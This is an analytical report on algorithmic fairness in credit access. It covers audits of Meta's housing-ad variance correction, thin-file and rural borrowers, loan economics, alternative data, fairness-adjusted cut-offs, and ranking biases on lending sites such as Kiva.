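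The model that chooses the direction receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance, to which Meta has added random noise for privacy. It doesn't receive anyone's race or sex. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and zip code. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if the system works, the result is the same as if Meta had used race and sex directly.

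The Justice Department and Meta agreed that, for housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views, variance must be no more than 10% in 91.7% of cases for sex and 81% of cases for race. The consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta pays and the department approved, confirmed that Meta met the targets from January to April 2024 and again from May to August. But Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied, and because it had no more detailed data for January to April, it created an artificial dataset to supplement the totals. It ran no advertisements of its own and received no information about costs.

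### An outside test

Imana, Shen and colleagues bought their own advertisements, as any customer could. They ran each one twice, once with a housing label, which turns the correction on, and once without it. None was for housing, because Meta could have rejected an unlabelled housing advertisement. The six advertisements were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. The researchers tested each for race and for sex on three audiences of 30,000 North Carolina voters, which made 36 pairs. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

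By Meta's own measure, the correction reduced variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 race tests, and to below 5% in 15 of them. There was less variance by sex to correct, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without the correction.

But the corrected advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by an average of 12.02%. These are nearly the same finding, because the budget was fixed. If $20 reaches 9.82% fewer people, each one costs about 11% more. The advertiser reaches fewer people for the same money, and fewer people who might have wanted the product hear about it.

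The researchers' baseline needs the most care because it is partly circular. They couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they used the average delivery of their own corrected advertisements, which was 42% Black and 58% White, and 45% male and 55% female. Results that resemble one another are always close to their own average, so the corrected advertisements would have scored well even if Meta had delivered them all in the same wrong proportions. The researchers did have a separate check. Meta matched the voters' names to accounts at different rates for different groups, and its size estimates implied that the matched audience was 43% Black and 45% male. These figures are close enough to the baseline to make the result for race believable, although they are shares of people and Meta's ratios are shares of views.

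The two copies of each advertisement went to separate audiences so that the copies wouldn't bid against each other. Other advertisers may have competed harder for one audience than for the other, but random selection and three repetitions make it unlikely that such differences explain the whole pattern. The researchers inferred race from region and, to save money, didn't repeat the tests with the regions swapped, so some of what looks like a racial gap may be regional. Earlier audits that did swap them got similar results. The correction took a few hours to start, so a one-day test may understate its effect over a longer campaign.

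### The same advertisement with a credit label

The researchers then ran the hair-product advertisement with a credit label and with an employment label. The results did not match those for the housing label, as they should have if Meta's voluntary correction were as strong as the one the settlement required.

| Label | Share of views going to Black users | Distance from the 42% baseline |
|---|---|---|
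| None | 60–65% | 18–23 points |
| Credit or employment | 55–60% | 13–18 points |
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2 points |

The credit and employment labels removed roughly a quarter of the skew, while the housing label removed nearly all of it. Variance under the credit and employment labels, which are voluntary, stayed above the 10% limit for housing. Imana and colleagues cite this as a reason for Meta to publish its targets for both areas.

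The content of the advertisement was the same each time, so the difference most likely comes from how Meta handled the labels. This is good evidence that the correction was weaker under the credit label, at least when the tests took place. But the tests covered only one advertisement and three audiences in one state, which is too small a sample to show how much weaker the correction usually is.

The credit-label comparison shows even less about who sees real loan advertisements. The researchers chose a hair product because they expected Meta to show it mainly to Black women, and a loan may start with a much smaller skew or one in the other direction. The effect on borrowers would also depend on the loan. If Meta showed an advertisement for a cheap loan mostly to White users, Black borrowers would miss a good offer. If it showed one for a very expensive loan mostly to Black users, the harm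 would come from seeing it. One of the six advertisements in the study was financial, but the researchers reported the credit-label comparison only for the hair product.

### Smaller gaps without more borrowers

The lost reach could be a sign of levelling down, which Imana and colleagues looked for in the six paired tests of the hair product. In four, both groups saw less of the advertisement after the correction. In a fifth, one group saw much less of it and the other didn't gain a matching amount. If the same thing happened with a loan, fewer Black borrowers and fewer White borrowers would hear about it, while Meta's variance score would improve.

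The settlement allowed this because it had no rule against a fall in total views. The researchers suggest adding one. They also propose that Meta change how it calculates total value or sets prices for these advertisements, so that it shares the cost with advertisers.

The settlement also measured variance by views rather than by people reached. If Meta showed an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance by sex would be zero against an even baseline of men and women. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for lawyers and regulators, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that fair delivery should mean reaching people fairly. The number of people reached is close to what matters for credit, since one woman can take out only so many loans.

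A further weakness is that each advertisement counts equally towards the targets, whether it has a thousand views or a million. The researchers estimated the possible effect using 32,867 political advertisements, assuming that views vary in a similar way among housing advertisements. The target for race allows Meta to leave 19% of advertisements uncorrected. If these were the advertisements with the most views, 78.9% of all views would be uncorrected, compared with about 19% if they were chosen at random. The researchers don't show that Meta left the most viewed advertisements uncorrected, and Guidehouse's check of the totals wasn't designed to detect this.

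The measure also leaves out many borrowers who are short of credit, because it has no category for disability, national origin, rural residence or limited credit history. The credit union's advertisement could have a variance of zero and still miss most of the farmers it was meant to reach.

### Splitting the budget

Advertisers could instead divide the money themselves. In 36 comparisons using the same six advertisements, Imana and colleagues compared one $20 campaign corrected by Meta's system with four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the vast majority, the split budget reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. So at least part of the lost reach comes from how Meta built its system and is not an unavoidable result of making delivery fairer.

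The method looks less cheap when compared with an ordinary, uncorrected campaign. Corpus and Koenecke tried it for the state agency and found that the more narrowly they targeted people, the more each view cost. Women were more expensive to reach than men, so spending equally on both did not produce equal numbers of views. In the campaign that maximised clicks, splitting the budget by sex cut men's share of spending from 56.3% to 49.9%, but their share of views only from 55% to 52.2%. In the other campaign, the split raised men's share from 48.6% to 52.6%, past the target.

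Splitting by sex also leaves out everyone whose sex Google can't infer, and these people are more likely to be poor or non-binary. Google doesn't let advertisers target them alone, so the researchers alternated between adding them to the men's campaign and the women's. This cost less, but men still got 54.7% of the views in the first campaign, which is statistically indistinguishable from the original 55%. The original campaigns ran for 31 weeks in 2024 and the split ones for six weeks in early 2025, so the season may account for some of these changes.

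A lender can't easily copy either experiment, because the platforms ban demographic targeting for credit. As of May 2026, Meta's *Special Ad Categories* rules require financial advertisements to go to all genders and generally to all ages from 18 up, and prohibit targeting by zip code. The ban prevents lenders from excluding women, but also prevents the credit union from setting aside half its budget for them. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split budgets on the advertiser's behalf, since it already estimates users' race for its own system.

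### What happened in 2026

Meta doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the 2025 evaluation. In its main public account of the system, Meta (2023) accepted that people's interests and activity can affect which groups see an advertisement even without demographic targeting. It said it would regularly measure the actual audience to bring it closer to the audience eligible to see the advertisement.

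In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. Under the agreement, Meta's duties to run the system and report on it ended with that term unless the two sides extended it, and neither appears to have announced an extension. The government's promise not to sue Meta again over the same allegations also covered only that term. It isn't publicly clear whether Meta still runs the system for housing or credit advertisements.

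The targeting limits were still in force in May 2026. By then, Meta had replaced the credit label with a broader one for financial products and services, which US advertisers have had to use since January 2025. Its rules for that label specify which audiences advertisers may choose, but don't mention the Variance Reduction System or any target for delivery.

Private lawsuits may now matter more. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, DC, alleging that its software steers for-profit college advertisements towards Black users and advertisements for public and nonprofit colleges towards White users. The court refused to dismiss the case that July, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, but did not decide whether Meta discriminated. The suit relies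 on local civil rights and consumer protection law. Brookings calls it one of the few cases to concern only the delivery of advertisements and not their targeting.

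## Why small, rural and thin-file borrowers drop out before any list is made

Suppose the farmer does see the credit union's advertisement and follows it to a comparison site. The site's eligibility filter removes every loan whose conditions she doesn't meet, such as a minimum size or proof of regular income, without any notice that those loans exist.

Fairness measures calculated from the finished list leave out borrowers who dropped out earlier. Suppose ten people on a site where lenders browse loan requests want small loans and ten want large ones, and a filter removes eight of the small requests and two of the large. If the site then gives the remaining ten requests equal exposure, its parity ratio is a perfect 1. But across all ten borrowers in each group, average exposure is only a quarter as high for those who wanted small loans as for those who wanted large ones.

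Borrowers like the farmer tend to fail the filter because their credit score is missing or unreliable, because the loan is too small to cover the cost of processing it, or because they can't supply the documents or use the channel the lender expects.

### People without a score

Thin-file borrowers have too little recorded credit history for a lender to score them reliably, and the most extreme cases have no score at all. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, estimated that 7.0 million American adults, or 2.7%, had no credit record in December 2020 (Kambara, 2025, *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*). Another 9.8% had a record with too little or no recent information for a standard model to score. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) gives matching figures of 7 million and 25 million, a total of 32 million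 adults without a score.

The CFPB has cut its estimate of the number of people with no credit record in 2010 from 26 million to 13.5 million, though the older figure is still widely cited. The original data left out people whose records showed only closed accounts, debts in collection or student loans not yet due. The correction moved most of these people from "no record" to "record but no score", so the share of adults without a score hardly changed, from 19.3% to 18.4%. A lender that requires a score would turn away people in either group.

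No equally current count exists for rural areas. The CFPB's research on where people without scorable records live predates the correction, and Kambara's update doesn't break the new figures down by location.

### Scores that are right less often

A borrower can have a credit score and still lose out because the score contains little information about her. Blattner and Nelson (2021, *How Costly is Noise?*) tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US score, predicted default among mortgage applicants. Refused applicants had no mortgage to default on, so the researchers checked whether they fell 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans.

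Accuracy here is measured by AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect score has an AUC of 1. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. Thin files were a large part of the reason. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two.

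Blattner and Nelson also modelled what a lender does with a noisy score. A sensible lender who knows that a score is unreliable gives it less weight and relies more on the average for similar applicants:

belief = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w that a lender puts on an applicant's own score falls as the noise in that score rises. Suppose creditworthiness runs from 0 to 100, the average applicant is at 50, and the lender approves anyone it estimates to be at 60 or above. Two applicants both score 70. The first has a long record and a w of 0.8, so the lender's estimate is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66, and she gets the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. If the second applicant's score is that much noisier than the first's, w drops to 0.45, the lender's estimate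 is 0.45 × 70 + 0.55 × 50 = 59, and the second applicant is refused.

Noisy scores can help thin-file applicants. If the cut-off were 45, a thin-file applicant scoring 40 would pass because the lender's estimate would be 45.5, while an applicant with the same score and a long record would fail with an estimate of 42. Noise harms good borrowers most where lenders are selective. In Blattner and Nelson's simulations of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for all groups reduced the gaps in approval rates by up to half.

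Blattner and Nelson tried to close the gap in accuracy with machine-learning models, separate models for each group, and training data reweighted so that each group counted equally, but none of these helped much. About half of the gap came from the contents of the credit files, which for disadvantaged groups more often showed few accounts, past defaults or only one kind of loan.

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, disagree. They trained a machine-learning model on the credit files of a million US households, using only information that scoring companies are allowed to use. The model's AUC was about 0.91, compared with about 0.85 for a conventional score, and accuracy improved most for young, low-income and minority borrowers. The model also ranked these borrowers higher than the conventional score did, partly because it put less weight on the length of their credit history.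 That length explains 15% of the variation in conventional scores but 8% in the model's.

The two teams in this dispute may have found different gains partly because they studied different people, though neither has tested this. Albanesi and Vamossy include people already in default, 85% of whom are still in default a quarter later, so their future is fairly easy to predict. Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, point out that people who build default models normally leave such borrowers out. Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, more than 90% of whom had another loan on file. Neither team's result covers the 7 million people with no file at all.

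Greater accuracy can also benefit some groups more than others. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the switch to machine learning. A more flexible model separates good risks from bad ones more sharply, so it raises the predicted risk of some borrowers and lowers that of others. In the paper's simulated market, credit expanded overall, but the gap in interest rates between racial groups widened.

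Some lenders might send doubtful cases to a person for review. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that this can create a new inequality, since the model would decline to decide more often for groups with incomplete histories, and they would face more reviews. A delayed approval can have the same effect as a refusal for a farmer who needs seed by a certain week.

### Loans too small to pay for themselves

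A perfect score wouldn't solve the next problem. Checking an application, preparing a contract and setting up repayments cost roughly the same for a small loan as for a large one. Suppose this costs a lender $150 per loan, and the lender earns a margin of 4% over one year after paying for its own funds and for expected defaults. Then:

smallest loan that breaks even = $150 ÷ 0.04 = $3,750

The farmer's $850 loan would earn the lender $34 but cost $150, a loss of $116. A system that ranks loans by profit and drops those that lose money would never show it to her, even if she were certain to repay. A $150 cost matters much less for large loans, since it is less than 0.1% of a $200,000 mortgage.

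Cheaper processing moves the line in direct proportion.

| Cost to process one loan | Smallest loan that breaks even | Result on an $850 loan |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | $3,750 | −$116 |
| $75 | $1,875 | −$41 |
| $30 | $750 | +$4 |
| $10 | $250 | +$24 |

These figures are for a loan repaid in full at the end of the year. If she repays in equal monthly instalments instead, she owes only a little over half the loan on average, so the lender earns correspondingly less and the line at $150 rises to about $6,900.

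A loan that becomes profitable gets on the list but not near the top. At a cost of $30 per loan, the $850 loan earns $4 and a $10,000 loan earns $370. If a bank's software is choosing which customers to contact, the farmer still comes last. The software might also offer her a larger loan than she needs, since a $4,000 loan is profitable even at the original cost.

The lender could instead raise the price, but recovering $150 from an $850 loan in a year would take a margin of nearly 18%. Lending apps that score people from data on their phones can reach borrowers whom banks leave out, but *Mindsets and Management* (2025) notes that the loans tend to be small and short, with high interest rates. Even if software cut the processing cost to $2, that would still be 4% of a $50 one-month loan, or 48% a year. Automation can therefore get a borrower past the filter without getting her a loan she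 can afford.

### Four branches to get a list of documents

Paperwork is harder to put into a formula. *Challenges and Opportunities in Providing Small Farmers Equal Access to Wealth* (de Santana, Chebabi and Millen, 2023) reports fieldwork on it in Brazil. One of the IBM researchers, who owned a small plot in the east of São Paulo state, talked with 16 people from the area over six months (11 farmers, three artisans and two microbrewery owners). He also tried to get a farm loan himself, which brought him into contact with four employees of one bank. The team also ran day-long workshops with staff from three banks.

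Brazil's subsidised rural credit cost borrowers between 2.5% and 4.5% a year, while other bank loans cost about 2% a month, which compounds to nearly 27% a year. Banks must lend 30% of their cash deposits as subsidised rural credit or pay fines of up to 40% of the shortfall. Yet 75% of the money goes to large farms. A target for total lending does not by itself correct this, because a bank can meet it more cheaply with a few large loans than with many small ones.

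The researcher planned a small distillery, took courses and asked his bank what documents he needed. He had to visit four branches to find out. At the first, an employee who didn't know wrote down the name of another branch. He finally got stuck on the requirement to prove a history of farm production, which a newcomer can't have. A farmer told him that the bank used to accept handwritten notes about production, but now also required papers on the property, the output and the guarantees.

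Digital channels hadn't solved this. Two of the farmers had tried the bank's automated service, failed to get help and gone to a branch. Another said a crop-advice app kept asking him the same questions. Only 61% of rural producers used smartphones, but nearly all farmers with internet access used WhatsApp, which the researchers suggest as a better place for a loan simulator.

Some farmers who got credit also paid for life insurance. One reported being told, "If you contract [a life] insurance, you'll get the credit right away." Another was at one point paying for three policies because they renewed automatically with each year's loan. This is a kind of steering, in which an intermediary directs a borrower to a product for its own benefit, and comparing interest rates wouldn't reveal it.

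De Santana and colleagues propose several recommender systems to help farmers apply for credit. One would ask a farmer a series of questions to identify the right credit line and the documents it requires. Another would suggest guarantees based on farmers with similar crops, land and location, and a third would offer project templates based on successful projects in similar conditions. Templates could help a good deal because the bank asks for a detailed plan, and corrections that delay approval by weeks can push back planting.

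The researchers did not build or test any of these ideas. The first looks the most promising, because software can tell applicants which documents are required, although it can't supply a missing production history. Suggestions based on similar borrowers would also depend on whose loans are in the records, and small farmers have the fewest. The researchers also mention using these records to recommend insurance prices, which would need careful limits given what the farmers had told them.

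The evidence comes from one community, and the four visits are one man's experience. The farmers knew him as a neighbour who worked in technology but didn't know he was studying them. This may have made them more candid, but it also kept him from asking for the personal details that would show how typical they were.

### Whether new data brings people in

When an applicant's credit file is empty, a lender can use alternative data, which is information from outside traditional credit reports, such as bank-account movements, phone use or mobile-money payments. Supporters argue that it reveals good borrowers whom credit reports miss, while critics argue that it measures the same disadvantages in a new way.

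Zhao and Cochran (2025) tested the supporters' argument in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research organisation. They combined credit records with bank-account data, then compared the models' predictions with how people repaid accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. At a cautious cut-off, a conventional model built on credit records approved 65.2% of consumers. Adding the bank data raised this by 0.5 percentage points, switching to machine learning raised it by 2.5, and doing both raised it by 3.0. At looser cut-offs, adding the bank data raised approvals by less or lowered them, but the models approved fewer people who later defaulted.

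These gains are modest and may understate the data's potential, because the sample had few people with little or no credit history. Zhao and Cochran think the results would have been stronger with more such people but acknowledge they can't show this. JP Morgan Chase and Capital One funded the study.

The evidence for small firms has a similar gap. FinRegLab's *Sharpening the Focus* (2025) examines recent bank statements as a supplement to business owners' personal credit scores, using a sample of over 38,000 loans from two online lenders. FinRegLab concluded that the extra data would probably increase access for owners short of finance. But the sample includes only firms that got a loan, so the study can show that bank statements sort borrowers better, but not how they would sort applicants the lenders turned away.

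Lenders also can't use bank-account data to assess people who have no account. According to World Bank figures from 2021, fewer than half of adults in Tanzania, Rwanda and Uganda had an account at a financial institution. Lenders there use phone data instead. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), which draws on fieldwork with Kenyan start-ups, describes how they build their data with workarounds such as "SMS scraping", in which software reads the text messages on a borrower's phone. Staff then interpret the messages using their own knowledge of how people in Kenya borrow and repay. According to the study, these steps could lead lenders to misread borrowers and automate existing bias.

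Critics worry most about proxies, which are data that stand in for a trait the lender isn't supposed to use, as a postcode can stand in for race. In *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, Kumar (2022) raises the concern that lenders could discriminate illegally in this way without knowing it. Phone data contains many possible proxies for poverty or rural life, such as an old handset or long gaps without a signal. Seasonal income could be another, and a model trained mainly on salaried people might treat a farmer's one large payment a year as a sign of instability.

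Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, looked for a different kind of harm to rural people, using survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. Their model starts with a simple score that a lender can explain, then adds a machine-learning correction that is much harder to explain. For each person they calculated how much of the result came from the simple part:

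share explained = simple score ÷ (simple score + size of the correction)

Predictions that scored below 0.7 were classed as opaque. Rural people were 18 percentage points more likely than urban people to get an opaque prediction, and people with no more than primary education were 32 points more likely than those with secondary schooling. Men and women hardly differed. If the pattern held for real loans, rural and less educated applicants would be less likely to get a clear explanation for a refusal, even though they would be the most likely to need one.

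The measure exaggerates this, though, as the researchers partly acknowledge. If two people have the same correction of 0.06 but simple scores of 0.60 and 0.10, their shares are 0.91 and 0.63. The second person counts as opaque only because their simple score was low. The model also predicted whether people had a bank account, not whether they repaid a loan, because no public African data on defaults records the traits the researchers wanted to check. Rural people are less likely to have accounts, so some of the 18 points probably comes from their lower simple scores.

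Hardly anyone has the data that could settle much of this dispute. To learn whether phone or bank data identifies good borrowers among the excluded, a lender would have to lend to some people it would normally refuse and record who repays. Until then, the case for alternative data rests mostly on borrowers who already had access to credit. The evidence is still stronger for bank-account data than for text messages, because income and spending bear directly on whether someone can repay, while the contents of messages are less closely linked to repayment.

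### Putting a fairness goal into the cut-off

A lender can also change how it uses the score without changing the data. Meursault and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia simulated this with US credit records from 2000 to 2021. They compared people in lower-income areas, where the typical income is less than 80% of that in the surrounding metropolitan area or state, with everyone else.

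When the lender used one cut-off for everyone, it approved 91% of the people outside lower-income areas who would repay, but only 85% of those inside them. Equal opportunity, a measure that compares only the people in each group who would repay, requires these rates to match. The researchers lowered the cut-off for lower-income areas until they did. They left it unchanged for everyone else, so no one outside those areas lost a loan.

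The change also raised the share of all residents of lower-income areas who would get a loan and then default, from 2.3% to 4.1%. The share who would get a loan and repay it rose from 58.6% to 68.2% according to the paper, but the second figure is almost certainly a misprint for 62.8%. If 58.6% of residents are 85% of the good borrowers, then 91% of the good borrowers is about 63% of residents. The printed figure would also make the policy profitable for the lender, but the researchers report that the policy loses money.

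With the corrected figure, every 1,000 residents would get 42 more good loans and 18 more loans that end in default. The researchers assume that a lender needs four good loans to make up for one default, but the extra loans include only slightly more than two good ones per default. The lender's simulated profit fell by about 0.6%. Defaults also harm borrowers, who may face debt collectors and court action and find it harder to borrow later, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*.

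Meursault and colleagues found that a better model helped to pay for the fairness goal but didn't achieve it alone. Machine learning predicted default more accurately in both kinds of area and left a large gap between them. When they combined it with the lower cut-off, the gap closed and the lender still earned slightly more than it had with the older model and a single cut-off. A lender could of course keep the better model and skip the fairness goal, which would earn it more still. (Searching for a different model with smaller gaps is another option, and one with its own legal history.)

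The simulation assumes that people would repay a new loan as they repaid their existing debts, and it leaves out the price of the new loan. Some newly approved borrowers might not be better off if the lender charged them much more. It also isn't clear that US law would allow a cut-off that depends on the neighbourhood, because neighbourhood is closely tied to race. In the journal version, Meursault and colleagues (2025) suggest testing the lower cut-off through special purpose credit programs, an exception that has let lenders favour disadvantaged groups under a written plan. The lower cut-off would do nothing for people without a score.

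Even when a lender approves two groups at equal rates, refused applicants in one group may be further from approval than those in the other. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) gives the example of two similar refused applicants, one of whom would need $200 more income to be approved and the other $400. In the paper's mortgage data, refused women were further from approval than refused men, even when the model passed the usual fairness tests. Training the model to equalise this distance cut the gap by more than half, with a modest effect on accuracy. A second version also took account of how a change in one figure, such as income, alters others, such as the debt ratio. It cut the gap by more than 90%, but the lender's expected losses rose.

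## How rankings trained on past lending repeat it

After a loan request passes the eligibility filter, a model ranks it based on how people responded to earlier requests. Those responses depended partly on where the earlier requests appeared, so the model can rank a request low because few people saw similar ones, even if those who did found them appealing.

### What the model learns from

On a site that recommends loans to lenders, the training data form a table with a row for each lender, a column for each loan and a mark wherever a lender clicked on or funded a loan. Matrix factorisation, a common method, gives every lender and every loan a short list of numbers. It adjusts these numbers until combining a lender's list with a loan's list roughly reproduces the marks, then uses the same calculation to predict values for the blank cells. The site shows each lender the loans with the highest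 predicted values.

Kiva has little lending data on each loan because a loan can take only so many lenders. At the $25 minimum, a $200 loan has room for eight. Liu and Burke (2018), in *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking*, used eight months of Kiva data, in which 178,788 lenders backed 113,738 loans through 853,269 transactions, or 7.5 per loan. To get more data on each item, they merged all loans that matched on country, purpose, sector, size band and the borrower's sex. A new request then gets the score of its type before any lender has seen it, so a farmer whose type has attracted few lenders starts near the bottom of the ranking.

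A blank in the table can mean that a lender saw the loan and passed it over, or that the lender never saw it. A model that treats every blank as a lack of interest counts loans the lender never saw as loans the lender passed over.

### Two groups of loans with equal appeal

Position bias is the error that arises because people click more on items near the top of a list, whatever those items are. Suppose two groups of loans are equally appealing, and 5% of the people who see either group click on it. The site places group A where 80% of its 1,000 visitors see it and group B where only 20% do, so group A gets 40 clicks and group B gets 10. Dividing by all 1,000 visitors gives click rates of 4% and 1%, and a model that ignores position estimates that group A is four times as appealing.

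The next round depends on how the site turns those rates into attention.

| What the site does next | Visitors who see A | Visitors who see B | Recorded rate for A | Recorded rate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares attention in proportion to the recorded rates | 80% | 20% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Shares attention in proportion to their squares | 94% | 6% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| Corrects for position first | 50% | 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

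With proportional sharing, the gap doesn't grow, but it is now based on twice as many visitors, so the evidence for it looks stronger. If a site favours its top scorers more steeply, modelled here by squaring the rates, the apparent gap grows from fourfold to sixteenfold in one round.

Now suppose group B is actually better, and 8% of the people who see it click. Its recorded rate is still only 1.6%, against 4% for group A. A site that sorts strictly by recorded rate will keep group B at the bottom indefinitely. A site that divides attention in proportion to recorded rates will give group B slightly more than half of it after three retrainings.

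### Correcting for position

The correction divides each recorded rate by the share of visitors who saw the group:

appeal = recorded click rate ÷ share of visitors who saw it

Dividing 4% by 0.8 gives 5% for group A, and dividing 1% by 0.2 gives 5% for group B. This counts each click on group A as 1.25 clicks and each click on group B as five. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting.

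The correction depends on the site's estimate of how many people saw each group. If the site estimates that 10% of visitors saw group B when 20% did, the formula makes group B look twice as appealing as it is. The corrected figure for group B is also less certain, because it comes from only ten clicks. With 1,000 visitors, chance would typically move it up or down by about 1.6 percentage points, twice as much as for group A. If nobody saw group B, the formula can't produce a figure, because it would divide zero by zero.

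### Popular types of loan

Popularity bias is a model's tendency to over-recommend items that already have many clicks or contributions. *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* reports this bias in matrix factorisation run on Kiva data. The paper uses that method partly because it provides a hard test for the fairness corrections. It groups the loans into 2,673 types, with an average of 41 lending actions each.

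Loans on Kiva stop collecting money once they are fully funded, so popularity can build up only around types of loan, such as loans from a particular region. Liu and Burke found that a model recommended loans from some regions more often, and from others less often, than their share of the loans on offer. Part of that difference may reflect lenders' real preferences, because the comparison doesn't show what lenders would choose if they saw every region equally often.

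Kiva personalises search results using the features of loans that a lender has funded before, according to Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues. A lender who began by funding whatever was at the top of the page could keep seeing similar loans, because the software would treat the page's original order as that lender's preference.

### What Kiva lenders prefer

Even a perfect correction for ranking position only recovers how lenders respond to what they see. Kiva lenders tend to lend more to people in countries that are near their own or culturally similar to it. Sabzehzar, Burtch and colleagues (2019) found in *The Role of Religion in Online Prosocial Lending* that religious differences between the lender's and borrower's countries reduce lending. This effect is stronger when the lender's country has more social hostility, and weaker with religious diversity and greater physical distance.

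Sarkar and Alvari found signs of the same pattern in how fast loans filled. Loans filled about two days sooner for each standard deviation increase in the number of migrants from the borrower's country living in the lender's country, and almost three days sooner for each standard deviation increase in women's share of the workforce relative to men's. Distance and differences in national income hardly mattered. Some of the other estimates are less certain. A colonial link between the two countries was associated with slower funding in the services-loan model and faster funding in the farm-loan model, and they measured that link using one randomly chosen lender per loan.

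Housing loans took 7.9 days longer to fund than others after adjustment, the largest gap in the study. Arts loans filled faster with or without the adjustment. In the raw averages they filled about five and a half days sooner, although the paper's text says the opposite. The retail gap depends on the adjustment, since it was only 0.6 days in the raw averages. The researchers discounted their estimates for education, manufacturing and clothing because there were too few loans to fit good models.

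A model trained on this record would correctly learn that housing loans fill slowly. If it ranked loans by predicted funding speed, it would put housing loans lower, and they would then take even longer to fill. Sarkar and Alvari forced their model to predict the same average funding time for a sector's loans as for all others, and the model stayed nearly as accurate. Such a model would no longer rank a loan lower because of its sector, although lenders who dislike housing loans could still skip them.

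Less is public about which countries lose out. The SCRUF researchers didn't name the 16 poorly funded countries they protected, or say whether the loan sizes they protected were large or small.

### Larger loans fill more slowly on Kiva

Sarkar and Alvari found that larger loans take longer to fund on Kiva. This is the reverse of the pattern at banks, where small loans are harder to get.

Much of the difference in how long Kiva loans take to fill may come from their size. The farmer's $850 request needs 34 contributions of $25, and a $2,000 request needs 80. The larger loan could take longer to fill even while attracting more money per day, so a longer wait doesn't prove that lenders like large loans less.

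The right correction depends on which loans a ranking favours. A model trained on funding speed at Kiva would tend to favour small requests, while a bank's model trained on profit would tend to favour large ones. A rule that promotes small loans could help a farmer seeking one from a bank, but on Kiva it could further promote loans that already fill quickly.

### Refused applicants leave no record

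Position correction could work for group B because 200 people had seen it, but it can't work for refused applicants because they have no repayment records to reweight. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated a lender that approved applicants with a model, observed who repaid, and retrained the model on the borrowers it had approved, 500 times. Tests on past borrowers led the lender to expect about 1.4% of approved loans to go bad, but about 21% did when the model was applied to new applicants from the whole population. The model improved as the data grew, but the loans it approved still went bad more often than those approved by a model trained on everyone's outcomes, by six percentage points on average.

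One remedy, reject inference, is to guess how refused applicants would have behaved and add the guesses to the training data. In the simulation, the researchers' own version recovered about a quarter of the loss. They also tested several versions on real microloans from Monedo, a lender operating in Spain. The crudest version, which assumes that every refused applicant would have defaulted, did worst. About 31% of the loans its model approved went bad, compared with 24% when the researchers ignored refused applicants and 22% with their own method. The crudest version is also the least fair, because assuming default does most harm to groups that lenders have refused in the past (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026, *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*).

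### Lending in order to learn

Exploration means showing or funding uncertain cases to learn from the result. A site loses little by exploring when it is only choosing what to display. If group B really did appeal to just 1% of viewers, showing it in place of group A on 100 visits would bring about one click instead of five, and the borrowers in group A would bear some of that loss.

Choosing applicants at random costs much more when the lender hands over money. The lender Monedo approved 1,967 applicants at random, and 66% of them fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of its usual borrowers. That is about 530 more bad loans than the same number of usual approvals would have produced.

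The same experiment also found good borrowers among the applicants Monedo would normally have refused. Monedo had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If those it would normally have accepted went bad at the usual 39%, then between 16% and 27% of those it would have refused kept up their payments. A lender can't find these people if it never lends to applicants it would normally refuse, but if it approved such applicants at random, it would make three to five bad loans for each good borrower it found.

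Defaults harm borrowers as well as lenders. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), another lending simulation, leaves out the harm to borrowers. It counts a default as the loss of the whole loan for the lender and no gain for the borrower. Most of the benefit from the loans goes to later applicants who resemble the borrowers who repaid.

### Smaller and safer experiments

A lender can correct biased data by approving some applicants it would normally refuse, and it can limit bad approvals by choosing only those just below its cut-off. *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) limits both how often the lender makes these approvals and how far below the cut-off it goes. In the paper's experiments, going further below the cut-off corrected the data faster but led to more bad approvals.

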